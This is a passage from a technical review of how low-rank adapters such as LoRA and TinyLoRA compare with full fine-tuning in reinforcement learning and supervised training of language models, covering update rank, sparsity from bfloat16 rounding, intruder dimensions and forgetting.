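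*SRPO* (2026) also used a training signal for every token, and reports that rank-128 LoRA reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on AIME 2024. At that rank, the adapter's capacity is unlikely to have limited accuracy.

### Evidence for a minimum rank

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) came to a different conclusion about rank 1 in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check.) They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model, which could already reason because of earlier SFT, on about 17,400 math problems. The table shows average accuracy on six math benchmarks.

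| Training | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| none | 40.5 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 42.3 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 |
| DoRA, rank 32 | 46.6 |
| full fine-tuning | 44.9 |

DoRA is a LoRA variant that trains the size and direction of the weights separately. Yin and colleagues conclude that rank-1 updates are not flexible enough for RL, and they advise against using standard LoRA for RL.

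The learning rate is a simpler explanation for the rank-1 result. Every method in Yin and colleagues' main comparison used a rate of 0.00001, and the other rates they list for their tests were lower. Thinking Machines found that LoRA needs about ten times the rate of full fine-tuning in RL too, so the rank-1 adapter may have barely changed during training. The differences between the other ranks are also hard to interpret, because rank 16 scored higher than rank 32 and three of the six benchmarks have only 30 problems each. When Yin and colleagues moved to a model with 7 billion weights, DoRA's lead over LoRA shrank from 4.1 points to 0.2.

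*Tina* describes reasoning models made by applying LoRA during RL to a base model that also has 1.5 billion weights. These models are competitive with the best RL-trained models built on the same base.

### Enough capacity, but failed training

Yin and colleagues also found that an update with enough capacity can still train poorly. PiSSA, which starts from the largest components of W, ended with an average accuracy of 0.2%, and MiLoRA, which starts from the smallest, ended at 18.0%. Both used the same rank as the LoRA run that scored 42.5% and started with the pretrained model's outputs unchanged.

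Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*, saw the same two methods collapse. Gradients were larger than with standard LoRA, and the model's outputs drifted further during training. They attribute the collapse to the adapters' starting directions and to the singular values that scale the starting matrices, which together make the updates too aggressive. Their own two methods start A from the same singular vectors without the singular values and start B at zero. Both trained stably and did better than standard LoRA.

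A lower learning rate might have prevented some of the collapse, since PiSSA needs only about a tenth of LoRA's learning rate in SFT. Either way, these adapters could represent a useful update, but training did not produce one.

### TinyLoRA

If RL supplies only a few hundred thousand bits, even a rank-1 adapter may be far larger than necessary, but ordinary LoRA can't go any lower. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, therefore developed TinyLoRA, which can train as little as a single number. It builds the update in four steps:

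1. Take the singular value decomposition of each pretrained matrix, W = UΣVᵀ, and keep only the r largest pieces. Morris and colleagues use r = 2. U and V hold the output and input directions of these pieces, and Σ holds their singular values. All three stay frozen.
2. Place a small r × r matrix R between them, so that the update is ΔW = UΣRVᵀ. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, trains the entries of R directly, which at r = 2 means four numbers per matrix.
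3. Build R from fixed random matrices P₁, …, Pᵤ as R = v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ, and train only the numbers v₁, …, vᵤ.
4. Share these numbers between matrices. Without sharing, a Llama 3 model with 80 layers and seven matrices in each would need at least 560 numbers. If all the matrices share the same list, u numbers are enough for the whole network.

Suppose the two largest singular values of W are 3 and 1, and R has 0.1 in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere. A unit input along W's second input direction produces an extra output of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 along W's first output direction. W has no such connection, so TinyLoRA can add connections as well as strengthen or weaken existing ones. But it can only combine W's strongest directions, in proportions largely fixed by the random matrices.

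TinyLoRA's update to each matrix has rank at most 2, so the method combines the low rank of LoRA with the small number of trained parameters in the intrinsic-dimension experiments.

### Results with 13 parameters

Morris and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO. They chose the best of seven learning rates for each adapter size, averaging over three seeds. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% when they trained 13 numbers (26 bytes), and to 95% when they trained 120. Training a single number added about 4 points.

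SFT gained much less from adapters this small. It reached 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, and worked best with at least a million. Morris and colleagues' explanation is that SFT has to store arbitrary choices of wording, while RL consistently rewards only features that go with correct answers. If a model opens half its solutions with "Let's see", and these are right no more often than the rest, the updates that make the phrase more likely and those that make it less likely cancel out over many attempts.

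The experiment does not fully isolate this effect, because the SFT runs used the dataset's answers while RL used the model's own. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT might behave differently on text the model wrote itself, so some of the gap may come from the source of the text rather than the form of the training signal.

They also trained on harder problems and tested on six math benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH and AIME 2024. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

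| Model | Untrained | Small update | Larger update | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 (16 numbers) | 45.0 (252) | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 (13) | 53.2 (196) | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 43.7 (196) | 52.8 (392) | 59.5 |

On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training 13 parameters gives about two-thirds of the gain from full training, and training 196 gives 87%. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training 196 parameters gives only 29% of the gain, and even training 100,352 leaves the model 4.5 points short of full training. The scores before training and after full training come from an earlier paper, so small gaps may come from differences in setup.

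The gain on GSM8K depends heavily on the test setup. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 76% in the first experiment but 88.2% in the broader suite. Training 13 numbers adds only 3.6 points to the higher baseline. The two baselines differ by 12.2 points because the same untrained model was tested in two ways, and that difference is most of the size of the 15-point gain reported in the first experiment.

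### Differences between models

Llama 3 models generally needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen2.5 models to perform equally well. With fewer than five trained numbers, Llama barely improved. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, though differences in architecture could also contribute. Larger Qwen2.5 models needed fewer trained numbers than smaller ones to reach 95% of their peak accuracy.

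Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, trained TinyLoRA on ten models from four families and showed that a search without gradients can also find such small updates. They used Bayesian optimisation, which tries values for the trained numbers, counts how many problems the model solves with them, and uses a statistical model of the results to choose the next values. With four or fewer trained numbers, the search generally matched or beat GRPO. On GSM8K and MATH, the two methods were within 1.6 points of each other for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, while the search led by up to 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over the models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the search needed about 2,000 solutions to pass GRPO's final accuracy, which took GRPO 101,000 solutions to reach. The comparison somewhat favours the search, because it directly optimised the measured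 accuracy, with the model always picking the most likely token, and GRPO can't do that. Still, 2,000 right-or-wrong results contain at most 2,000 bits, far fewer than the 320,000 in the MATH run.

### Compressing an update to prove that it generalises

A very small update also makes it possible to prove that a model will do well on new problems. If an update takes C bits to describe, there are at most 2^C updates of that length. When C is small compared with the number of training problems, it is unlikely that any of these updates does well on all those problems by luck.

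Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turned this into a guarantee for models trained with RL. For rewards of 0 or 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy on training problems − (1 + 1/√n) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

Here m is the number of training problems and n is the number of answers the model writes for each. In their math experiment, C was 7,726 bits, m was 456,285 and n was 64. With δ = 0.05, the guarantee is 8.6 points below the accuracy on the training problems. Estimating that accuracy from a sample of 4,096 problems lowers the guarantee by another 2.2 points. For a rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters at 2 bits each, the formula would subtract about 240 points, so the guaranteed accuracy would be below zero.

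Zhu and colleagues got their short descriptions in three stages:

- They trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on Qwen3.5-4B with RL. This was the teacher.
- They trained a TinyLoRA student of 3,984 numbers. The student wrote its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities supplied a signal for every token.
- They rounded each of the student's numbers to one of five values, which brought the whole update down to between 3,426 and 7,987 bits.

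They did this for math, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the students' measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The guarantee covers only new problems of the same kind as the training problems.

This is the best evidence that tiny updates can work outside math. But some of the gain may come from learning the answer format, since the database task in particular rejects answers in the wrong form.

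Zhu and colleagues also trained TinyLoRA directly with RL. After the same number of steps, its training rewards on math were about 10% lower than with the teacher's help. A good update of a few thousand bits existed, but training with RL alone did not produce one as good in that many steps.

### Other tasks outside math

RL from human feedback uses a reward based on people's preferences instead of correct answers. Li, Zhang and Giannakis cite a study of LLaMA-7B in which LoRA matched or slightly outperformed full fine-tuning with this kind of reward.

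LoRA clearly falls short of full fine-tuning on some tasks that require many steps, but the studies that found this trained on examples rather than with RL. *TimeWarp* (2026) trained agents to use websites and reports that LoRA did much worse than full fine-tuning at every rank tried. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 2,700 conversations about insurance claims. Another language model graded how well the trained models completed the task, and rank-128 LoRA scored 2.10, compared with 4.47 for full fine-tuning. These results don't show that RL on the same tasks would need a high rank.

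In a robotics experiment that does use RL, a very small update sharply reduced success on tasks outside the training set. Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, used TinyLoRA to make a robot model with 7 billion weights carry objects higher, training on two simulated tasks and testing on eight others. Training 256 numbers with GRPO raised the carrying height by 65 mm on average, and the robot still succeeded in 93% of attempts at the trained tasks. On the other eight tasks, its success rate fell from 96% to 54%. Scaling the whole update down to 60% of its size raised that rate to 93% but halved the gain in height.

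Larger adapters generally offered a better trade-off. Tcheng and Zhu scaled each update until the robot succeeded in 90% of attempts at the other tasks, then compared the remaining gain in height on the trained tasks. With GRPO, the gain was 2.7 times as large with 256 trained numbers as with 64, but slightly smaller with 384 than with 256. They did not test ordinary LoRA or full fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show whether a much larger update would have preserved more. The reward did not include the other eight tasks, and training only 256 numbers did not protect them.

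## What do the weight changes look like?

Full fine-tuning doesn't restrict the rank of its updates, and by the usual measures their rank is very high, even in RL, where rank-1 adapters can match full fine-tuning. Yet when researchers kept only the strongest direction in each matrix of finished RL updates, the model retained nearly all of its accuracy on math. Both findings can be true because most of an update's rank can come from many weak changes that contribute little to the task.

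### The rank of an unrestricted update

Biderman and colleagues examined Llama-2-7B during continued pretraining on code, where LoRA had clearly fallen behind full fine-tuning. At eight points between 0.25 and 20 billion tokens, they computed the singular value decomposition of the full fine-tuning updates and counted the components needed to capture 90% of each update's variance (the sum of its squared entries). The update to one query matrix needed about 2,000 of its 4,096 components. The pretrained and fine-tuned matrices needed about as many.

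At the earliest checkpoint, the count was already 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank, and it rose during training. It was higher in MLP matrices than in attention matrices, and lower in the first and last layers than in the middle layers.

A high count doesn't show that the task needed that many directions, so these numbers may not explain why LoRA did worse. Biderman and colleagues got similar spectra (lists of singular values in order of size) by adding a little random noise to a weight matrix, and noise contains nothing useful for a task. They also point out that SFT updates, which they did not analyse, might have a lower rank.

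### Sparse updates with full rank

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of publicly released models before and after RL. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had not changed. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, after more than 8,000 training steps, still had 86.0% of its original weights. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. (They count DPO, or direct preference optimisation, as RL. It trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, which the model need not have written itself.)

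The changes were spread about evenly over the layers and matrices, except that the layer norms hardly changed. In the four models with reported ranks, the updates had 99.2% to 99.8% of the highest possible rank. Sparse matrices, such as diagonal ones, can have full rank. This strict count is less informative than the 90% count.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs from the start, but trained only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models were almost identical to those from the first runs. One new model solved 72.2% of the 500 test problems from MATH, compared with 69.8% for its counterpart from the first run. So the other weights did not need to change. But finding out which weights to train had required a complete run first.

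RL may change few weights because it trains on text close to what the model would write anyway. Penalties that keep the model near its starting point had little effect on how many weights changed.

### How rounding hides small changes

A later study traced much of this sparsity to how the weights are stored. Most open models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. Neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.0078 apart between 1 and 2, and 0.0005 apart near 0.1. If a weight changes by less than half the gap, it is rounded back to its old value.

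Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Near 0.001, adjacent bfloat16 values are about 0.000008 apart, so a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead used a test equivalent to requiring identical stored values. By this measure, RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged.

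In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the 0.00001 tolerance to some of the same models, which shows how much the choice of tolerance matters. The table gives the percentage of weights counted as unchanged.

| Model after RL | Tolerance of 0.00001 | Exact comparison |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 77.4 | 53.8 |
| DeepCoder-1.5B | 70.3 | 45.5 |

Rounding can also raise an update's rank. Suppose training tries to add 0.001 to every entry of a small matrix:

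```
   pretrained W        intended change         stored change
   | 0.1   1  |        | 0.001  0.001 |        | 0.001    0   |
   |  1   0.1 |        | 0.001  0.001 |        |   0    0.001 |
```

The change is large enough to alter the stored entries of 0.1 but too small to alter the entries of 1. The intended change has rank one, but the stored change has rank two and looks 50% sparse. An RL update could therefore be both sparse and full-rank partly because of how the software stored it.

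Most of the sparsity disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which made more of the changes large enough to register. They also cite a finding from *RL's Razor* that the sparsity mostly vanishes when the weights are stored with 32 bits. The contrast with SFT may also be partly due to RL's usually lower learning rates. For example, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) used 0.000001 for RL and 0.00001 for SFT in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*.

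Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. The training software kept its gradient sums and running averages in 32 bits, and the visible changes form stripes along particular rows or columns of the matrices. They conclude that training changes certain parts of each matrix more than others, and that rounding makes this uneven pattern look like sparsity.

### Do RL updates avoid the main directions?

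Zhu and colleagues also examined how fine-tuning changes the principal directions of the pretrained matrix, meaning the singular vectors with the largest singular values. RL barely rotated these directions and left the singular values nearly the same, while SFT changed both much more. RL therefore seems to create few intruder dimensions, which are principal directions of the fine-tuned matrix that don't resemble any singular vector of the original.

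In the comparison of individual weights, a weight counted as "principal" if its entry was among the largest after the matrix was rebuilt from only its largest singular components. RL changed fewer principal weights, and more weights close to zero, than expected by chance.

Rounding complicates this comparison, because principal weights tend to be large, and a large weight needs a large change before its stored value moves. But Zhu and colleagues also have evidence from training only some of the weights. When they restricted RL to the most principal half, the model moved away from its starting behaviour more slowly than with any other selection they tried. The model learned much as it did in full fine-tuning when they trained only the non-principal weights and those close to zero, about 70% of the total.

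An experiment in *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* (2026) seems to show the opposite. Zhang, Yu and colleagues kept only the strongest part of each finished RL update, then removed whatever lay outside the principal directions of the pretrained matrix. For each model, they looked for the smallest share of directions that preserved the gain from RL. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

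| Model | Directions kept | Before RL | Full update | Reduced update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (1.5 billion weights) | 1% | 31.7 | 40.3 | 40.2 |
| Polaris (4 billion) | 10% | 72.5 | 78.8 | 78.0 |
| OLMo-3.1 Think (32 billion) | 1% | 74.5 | 79.6 | 78.9 |
| OLMo-3.1 RL-Zero (7 billion) | 30% | 22.1 | 50.2 | 49.0 |

Zhang and colleagues think the last model needed many more directions because it went straight from pretraining to RL on math, while the others could already reason well. On a model with more than 4,000 steps of RL, the reduced update kept much of the gain but did not match the full update. The method also worked less well for RL on code unless the model had first learned from code examples.

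Zhu and colleagues looked at where most of the change lies, while Zhang and colleagues tested which part of it improves the scores. The part of an update that lies in the principal directions can be small and still produce most of the improvement. It also need not rotate the subspace those directions span. For example, if a matrix's two strongest output directions are the x and y axes, an update that only mixes them does not rotate the xy-plane.

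### Do separate runs make the same changes?

Runs that start from the same model tend to change many of the same weights. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a run with a different random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL runs that started from one model but used different data and algorithms. When they compared pairs of runs in a middle layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in at least one run changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance.

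Zhu and colleagues attribute this agreement to the structure of the pretrained matrices. To test this, they rotated some matrices in a way that left the model's outputs the same. In the rotated layers, the changes overlapped with those from an ordinary run no more than expected by chance, while the overlap in other layers stayed high. This fits their explanation, but rotation also alters which entries are large, so rounding hides different changes.

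Wu and colleagues found much less agreement when they compared the updates themselves. For two pairs of RL-trained models, they computed the cosine similarity between the updates at each layer, which is 1 if the updates point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity was close to 0 at almost every layer. They conclude that separate RL runs find different shortcuts to the same skill.

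Both results can be true of the same runs. For example, the updates (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) change the same two weights, yet their cosine similarity is zero.

Another way to test whether two models' updates are compatible is to merge the models, most simply by averaging their weights. When Wu and colleagues merged two RL-trained models, every standard method produced a model that was worse at grade-school math than the two were on average. The same methods improved a pair of SFT models.

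Zhang and colleagues had more success merging a math model and a code model, both trained with RL from the same 1.5-billion-weight model. The math model scored 40.3% on AIME 2024, and simple averaging lowered this to 36.3%. TIES, which drops small changes and resolves conflicts of sign, gave 42.1%. Reducing the math update to its principal part before merging gave 43.4%, and that merged model also did slightly better on code than the code model. So RL updates are not always incompatible, and some of the conflict seems to come from parts of the math update that the math skill doesn't need.

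### Keeping only the strongest direction

Cai and colleagues tried the most extreme reduction. They took the SVD of each matrix's finished update and kept only the piece with the largest singular value. They then enlarged this piece until it had the same norm as the whole update, and added it to the pretrained matrix:

W' = W + (‖ΔW‖ / σ₁) × σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value of ΔW, and u₁ and v₁ are its output and input directions. Across the RL-trained models tested, the resulting model had on average about 99% of the fully trained model's accuracy on reasoning problems. This is a share of the final accuracy, so it can look better than a share of the gain from training would. On MATH, for instance, one of the models already had 87% of its final accuracy after a tenth of the training.

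They compared several kinds of training in the same way. In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own answers and learns from a stronger model's probabilities for each token. In ordinary distillation, it imitates answers that the stronger model wrote. The last column gives accuracy on the 500 MATH problems with only the enlarged piece, as a percentage of the fully trained model's accuracy.

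| Training | Average norm of ΔW | Strongest piece's share of the norm | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56.4% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62.3% |
| RL | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that this dominance of a single direction is strongest in RL and absent in SFT. But the rows also differ in starting model and update size, and accuracy falls steadily as the update gets larger. Putting the whole norm of a very large update into one direction could break the model, and a score of 2.5% suggests that it did.

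The SFT model kept only 46.8% of its accuracy even with the strongest 90% of the directions. In a noise-like matrix, the weakest 10% would hold only about 0.1% of the squared size, so it is hard to see why removing them would do so much damage. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that SFT needs a high rank.

The enlargement also matters for RL. If the strongest piece has 19.3% of the update's norm, the formula makes it about five times as strong as training did. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* that without the enlargement, this piece would be too weak to have an effect. Cai and colleagues also found that several of the next-strongest pieces improved reasoning when used alone, though by less. So the original update probably spreads its effect over several directions, and strengthening one of them makes up for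 losing the others. Zhang and colleagues' procedure doesn't enlarge the pieces it keeps, which may be why it needed at least 1% of the directions.

During training, the strongest direction changed in a fairly regular way. Cai and colleagues extrapolated it from the first 40% of an RL run, and the extrapolated model averaged 53.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 46.3% for the actual model at the 40% mark and 53.4% at the end of the run. With two other RL algorithms, the extrapolated models scored about two points below the fully trained ones. They fitted the trend to accuracy on MATH, which was also one of the six benchmarks.

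### What happens to other abilities?

Ye and colleagues tested what else changes when only the enlarged piece remains. The table shows percentage scores for one model with 7 billion weights and, for comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | After RL | Strongest piece only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 78.7 | 78.2 | 74.6 |
| General knowledge | 74.6 | 74.3 | 71.2 |
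| Harder knowledge and reasoning | 45.0 | 52.9 | 49.6 |
| Safety | 78.3 | 77.4 | 73.2 |

Three other models lost between 2.6 and 7.2 points on these tests, except that one of them got better at following instructions. A fifth model improved on three of the four tests, and its safety score rose from 45.2% to 66.1%. It was the only model also trained with SFT, and Ye and colleagues suggest that dropping the weaker pieces undid some of the damage from SFT.

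They conclude that the weaker pieces of an RL update preserve the model's other abilities. But the strongest piece, which they enlarged, may itself cause the losses. On three of the tests in the table, the reduced model scored lower than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If RL started from that model, the loss can't come just from discarding part of the update, because discarding all of it would restore the original scores. Testing the strongest piece at its original strength would help separate the two explanations.

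In another experiment, Ye and colleagues replaced the accumulated weight change with its strongest component every 10 training steps, then continued training from there. The model earned clearly lower rewards on the training problems than with ordinary RL, but did only slightly worse on new ones. Part of what a model normally learns from RL may therefore help only with the training problems. The models trained this way also scored lower on safety.

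### How LoRA's directions change during training

LoRA fixes the maximum rank of the weight update in advance, but how much of that rank the update uses depends on training. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked this in eight Llama and Qwen models with rank-16 adapters, trained on math problems.

They measured the effective rank. If pᵢ is the share of the update's squared size in piece i, then

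effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The effective rank equals 16 if all 16 pieces are the same size and 1 if one piece makes up the whole update. An update with singular values 3 and 1 has shares of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an effective rank of 1.38.

In RL, the effective rank fell during training at all four learning rates tested, from 0.000005 to 0.005. In SFT, it fell at the lowest and highest rates, but at the two middle rates it began to rise after about 25 steps. For models that benefited from SFT, the middle rates also gave the best results. This is consistent with SFT using more directions, but it doesn't prove that the extra directions caused the improvement.

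To find the cause, Liu and colleagues turned SFT into RL one step at a time. Replacing the dataset's answers with correct answers written by the model barely changed the pattern. The pattern changed when they weighted each answer by its advantage (its reward minus the average reward for the problem) instead of its reward. If the model gets one of four attempts right, the correct answer's weight goes from 1 to 0.75, and each wrong answer's weight goes from 0 to −0.25.

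Their explanation is that answers to the same problem have much in common, so training on them pushes the network's parameters in similar directions. The new weights on the answers add up to zero, which cancels most of this common push and leaves mainly the differences between right and wrong answers. In a simplified mathematical model, the useful part of the gradient concentrates the update in a few directions, while random variation spreads it out. Subtracting the average weakens the spreading more than the concentration, so the effective rank falls.

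At low learning rates, the adapter's directions also rotated much faster in RL than in SFT. This may still be compatible with the regular path that Cai and colleagues found, because Liu and colleagues' measure gives all 16 directions equal weight, however small their singular values. The strongest direction could stay fairly steady while many weak ones turn, although Liu and colleagues did not test this.

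### A useful direction hidden in noise

An update can have full rank even when a task needs only one direction. For example, an update might consist of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of random noise, whose entries have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s, plus one useful direction with a singular value of 300s. The noise has a Frobenius norm of about 4,096s, and its largest singular value is about 2 × √4,096 × s = 128s.

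| | Noise alone | Noise plus the useful direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Singular vectors needed for 90% of the variance | about 2,090 | about 2,085 |
| Largest singular value | 128s | about 314s |
| Second-largest singular value | just under 128s | about 128s |

The useful direction holds only 300² / (4,096² + 300²), or about 0.5%, of the variance. It does not show up in either of the usual counts, and the 90% count is close to the 2,000 that Biderman and colleagues found. But the largest singular value is far larger than the rest, and its singular vectors closely match the useful direction, with a squared cosine of about 0.95. If the useful direction had a singular value below about 64s, the SVD could not distinguish it from the noise.

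A direction with so little of the variance can still control the output. For an input of length 1 along the useful input direction, the useful part of the update adds 300s along a single output direction. The noise adds about 64s in total, spread over 4,096 output directions, so only about s falls along any one of them. For a random input of the same length, the useful part typically adds less than 5s, while the noise still adds about 64s. The useful direction therefore has a large effect on inputs that resemble the task and little effect on others.

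In this example, if two runs learned the same useful direction but had independent noise, the cosine similarity between their updates would be only about 0.005. The near-zero similarities that Wu and colleagues measured therefore don't rule out a shared direction, although noise alone would not explain why merging made the models worse.

Ye and colleagues found that the singular values of RL updates start with one large value, fall rapidly, and then decline in a long, nearly straight line. They take the regular decline as a sign that training produced it systematically, but noise has a similar pattern. In the example, the singular values after the largest one start at 128s and fall to about 81s a quarter of the way down the list, 52s halfway down and 25s three-quarters of the way down.

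In real RL updates, the strongest direction stands out even more. It accounts for 19.3% of the norm on average in Cai and colleagues' measurements, compared with about 7.6% in the example and 3.1% in pure noise. RL updates to vision-language models seem concentrated too. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that singular values in the middle and later layers fall off more steeply in RL updates than in updates from the preceding SFT stage.

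An update can therefore have a higher rank than the task needs. Still, some of the weak directions in a real update may be useful. In continued pretraining on code, even LoRA at rank 256 fell well short of full fine-tuning, so the task may have needed many of the directions that Biderman and colleagues counted. Their spectra can't show how many, but one could find out by cutting the update from full fine-tuning down to different ranks and testing the model at each, as Cai and colleagues did for RL.

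## Do low-rank and full fine-tuning reach the same solution?

Two fine-tuned models can do equally well on a task and still differ in their weights and other abilities. LoRA often adds a few strong new directions to the weight matrices, which full fine-tuning almost never does. A model trained with LoRA on a single task usually keeps more of its earlier abilities than a fully fine-tuned one, though it can lose more at high learning rates or over a series of tasks.

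### New directions in the weights

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. After LoRA, some of the singular vectors with the largest singular values were unlike any singular vector of the pretrained matrix. The paper calls these intruder dimensions.

To count them, they take the ten singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix with the largest singular values. For each one, y, they compute the cosine of its angle with every singular vector xᵢ of the pretrained matrix, ignoring the sign. The vector y is an intruder if even its best match falls below a chosen threshold ε, such as 0.5:

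maxᵢ |cos(y, xᵢ)| < ε

The singular vectors of a square pretrained matrix span the whole space, so y is always a combination of them. An intruder is a new combination that has a low cosine with each of them. In two dimensions, y must have a cosine of at least 0.71 with one of them, but in 4,096 dimensions, an even combination has a cosine of only 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, with each.

Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Base on six classification tasks and examined existing Llama models, including those Biderman and colleagues had trained on code and math. LoRA produced intruders at ranks up to 16 in RoBERTa and up to at least 256 in Llama-2-7B. Full fine-tuning produced almost none, as did a rank-2,048 adapter trained on math. The contrast was sharpest among the strongest directions. When the count included weaker directions, LoRA and full fine-tuning looked very similar in the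 Llama-2 models trained on programming answers.

Other groups have since found intruders. *VeFA* (2025) reports them in RoBERTa-Large on several language tasks. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, found them in several families of language model, including one without attention layers, but their frequency varied widely. With rank-256 adapters, 91% of the adapted matrices in Mistral-7B had an intruder, compared with 8% to 17% in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and none in OLMo-2-7B. Full fine-tuning produced intruders in 0.5% of the Qwen model's matrices and 0% of the Llama model's.

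Xie and Alanwar attribute the difference to how concentrated the update is. Suppose a direction needs a strength of about 10 to stand out in a pretrained matrix. An update with a norm of 20 easily passes this threshold if it lies in a single new direction, but if it is spread evenly over 400 directions, each has a strength of only 1. In their full fine-tuning runs, the updates were spread over roughly 350 to 400 directions, and the strongest new direction reached less than 1% of the threshold.

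They also added artificial updates, all with the same norm, to matrices from Qwen. An update along a single random direction created an intruder in every matrix, while an update along a single direction aligned with the strongest pretrained ones created none. So creating an intruder requires a strong update concentrated in a direction unlike the strongest pretrained ones.

### How much does each method forget?

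Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting in Llama-2-7B with three multiple-choice tests, on everyday situations, ambiguous pronouns and school science. The table shows average accuracy in percent late in training, so a lower score means more forgetting. Random guessing would average about 33%.

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 61.7 (rank 256) | 54.5 |
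| Programming answers | 50.9 (rank 64) | 41.4 |
| Mathematical web pages | 61.6 (rank 256) | 61.3 |
| Math answers | 56.7 (rank 256) | 55.9 |

On code, LoRA caused much less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but on math the difference was under one point. Forgetting generally increased over training with both methods, and it was greater at higher LoRA ranks.

The 9.5-point gap on programming answers overstates LoRA's advantage, because the rank-64 adapter had also learned less about programming. The rank-256 adapter is a fairer comparison because it matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval, and it still forgot less. Shuttleworth and colleagues found the same with RoBERTa. The two methods had nearly equal accuracy on the new tasks, but the LoRA model remained better at predicting text like its pretraining data. So learning less doesn't fully explain why LoRA forgets less.

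A more recent comparison supports the same conclusion. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) trained a Qwen model on medical exam questions. The model's score rose from 34.4% to 39.0% with LoRA and to 39.8% with full fine-tuning. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 17% with LoRA and 44% with full fine-tuning, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell by 6 points with LoRA and 9.3 points with full fine-tuning.

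### A better trade-off, or only less learning?

A model that barely changes will forget little, so LoRA and full fine-tuning should be compared by how much they forget for a given amount of learning. Biderman and colleagues plotted forgetting against learning for every training length and got mixed results. When trained on code, LoRA forgot less at the same HumanEval score, within the range of scores it could reach. When trained on math answers, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off. When trained on mathematical web pages, the two methods' curves overlapped at first, but full fine-tuning then reached much higher GSM8K scores without forgetting more.

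These comparisons used the learning rate that was best for learning the new task. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduced the pattern of LoRA learning less and forgetting less when it used only that rate. When it tried a range of rates, some fully fine-tuned checkpoint always learned more and forgot less than LoRA. One of its comparisons used GPT-2, a small and old model, and trained it with the same optimiser as in pretraining, which the paper recommends to reduce forgetting.

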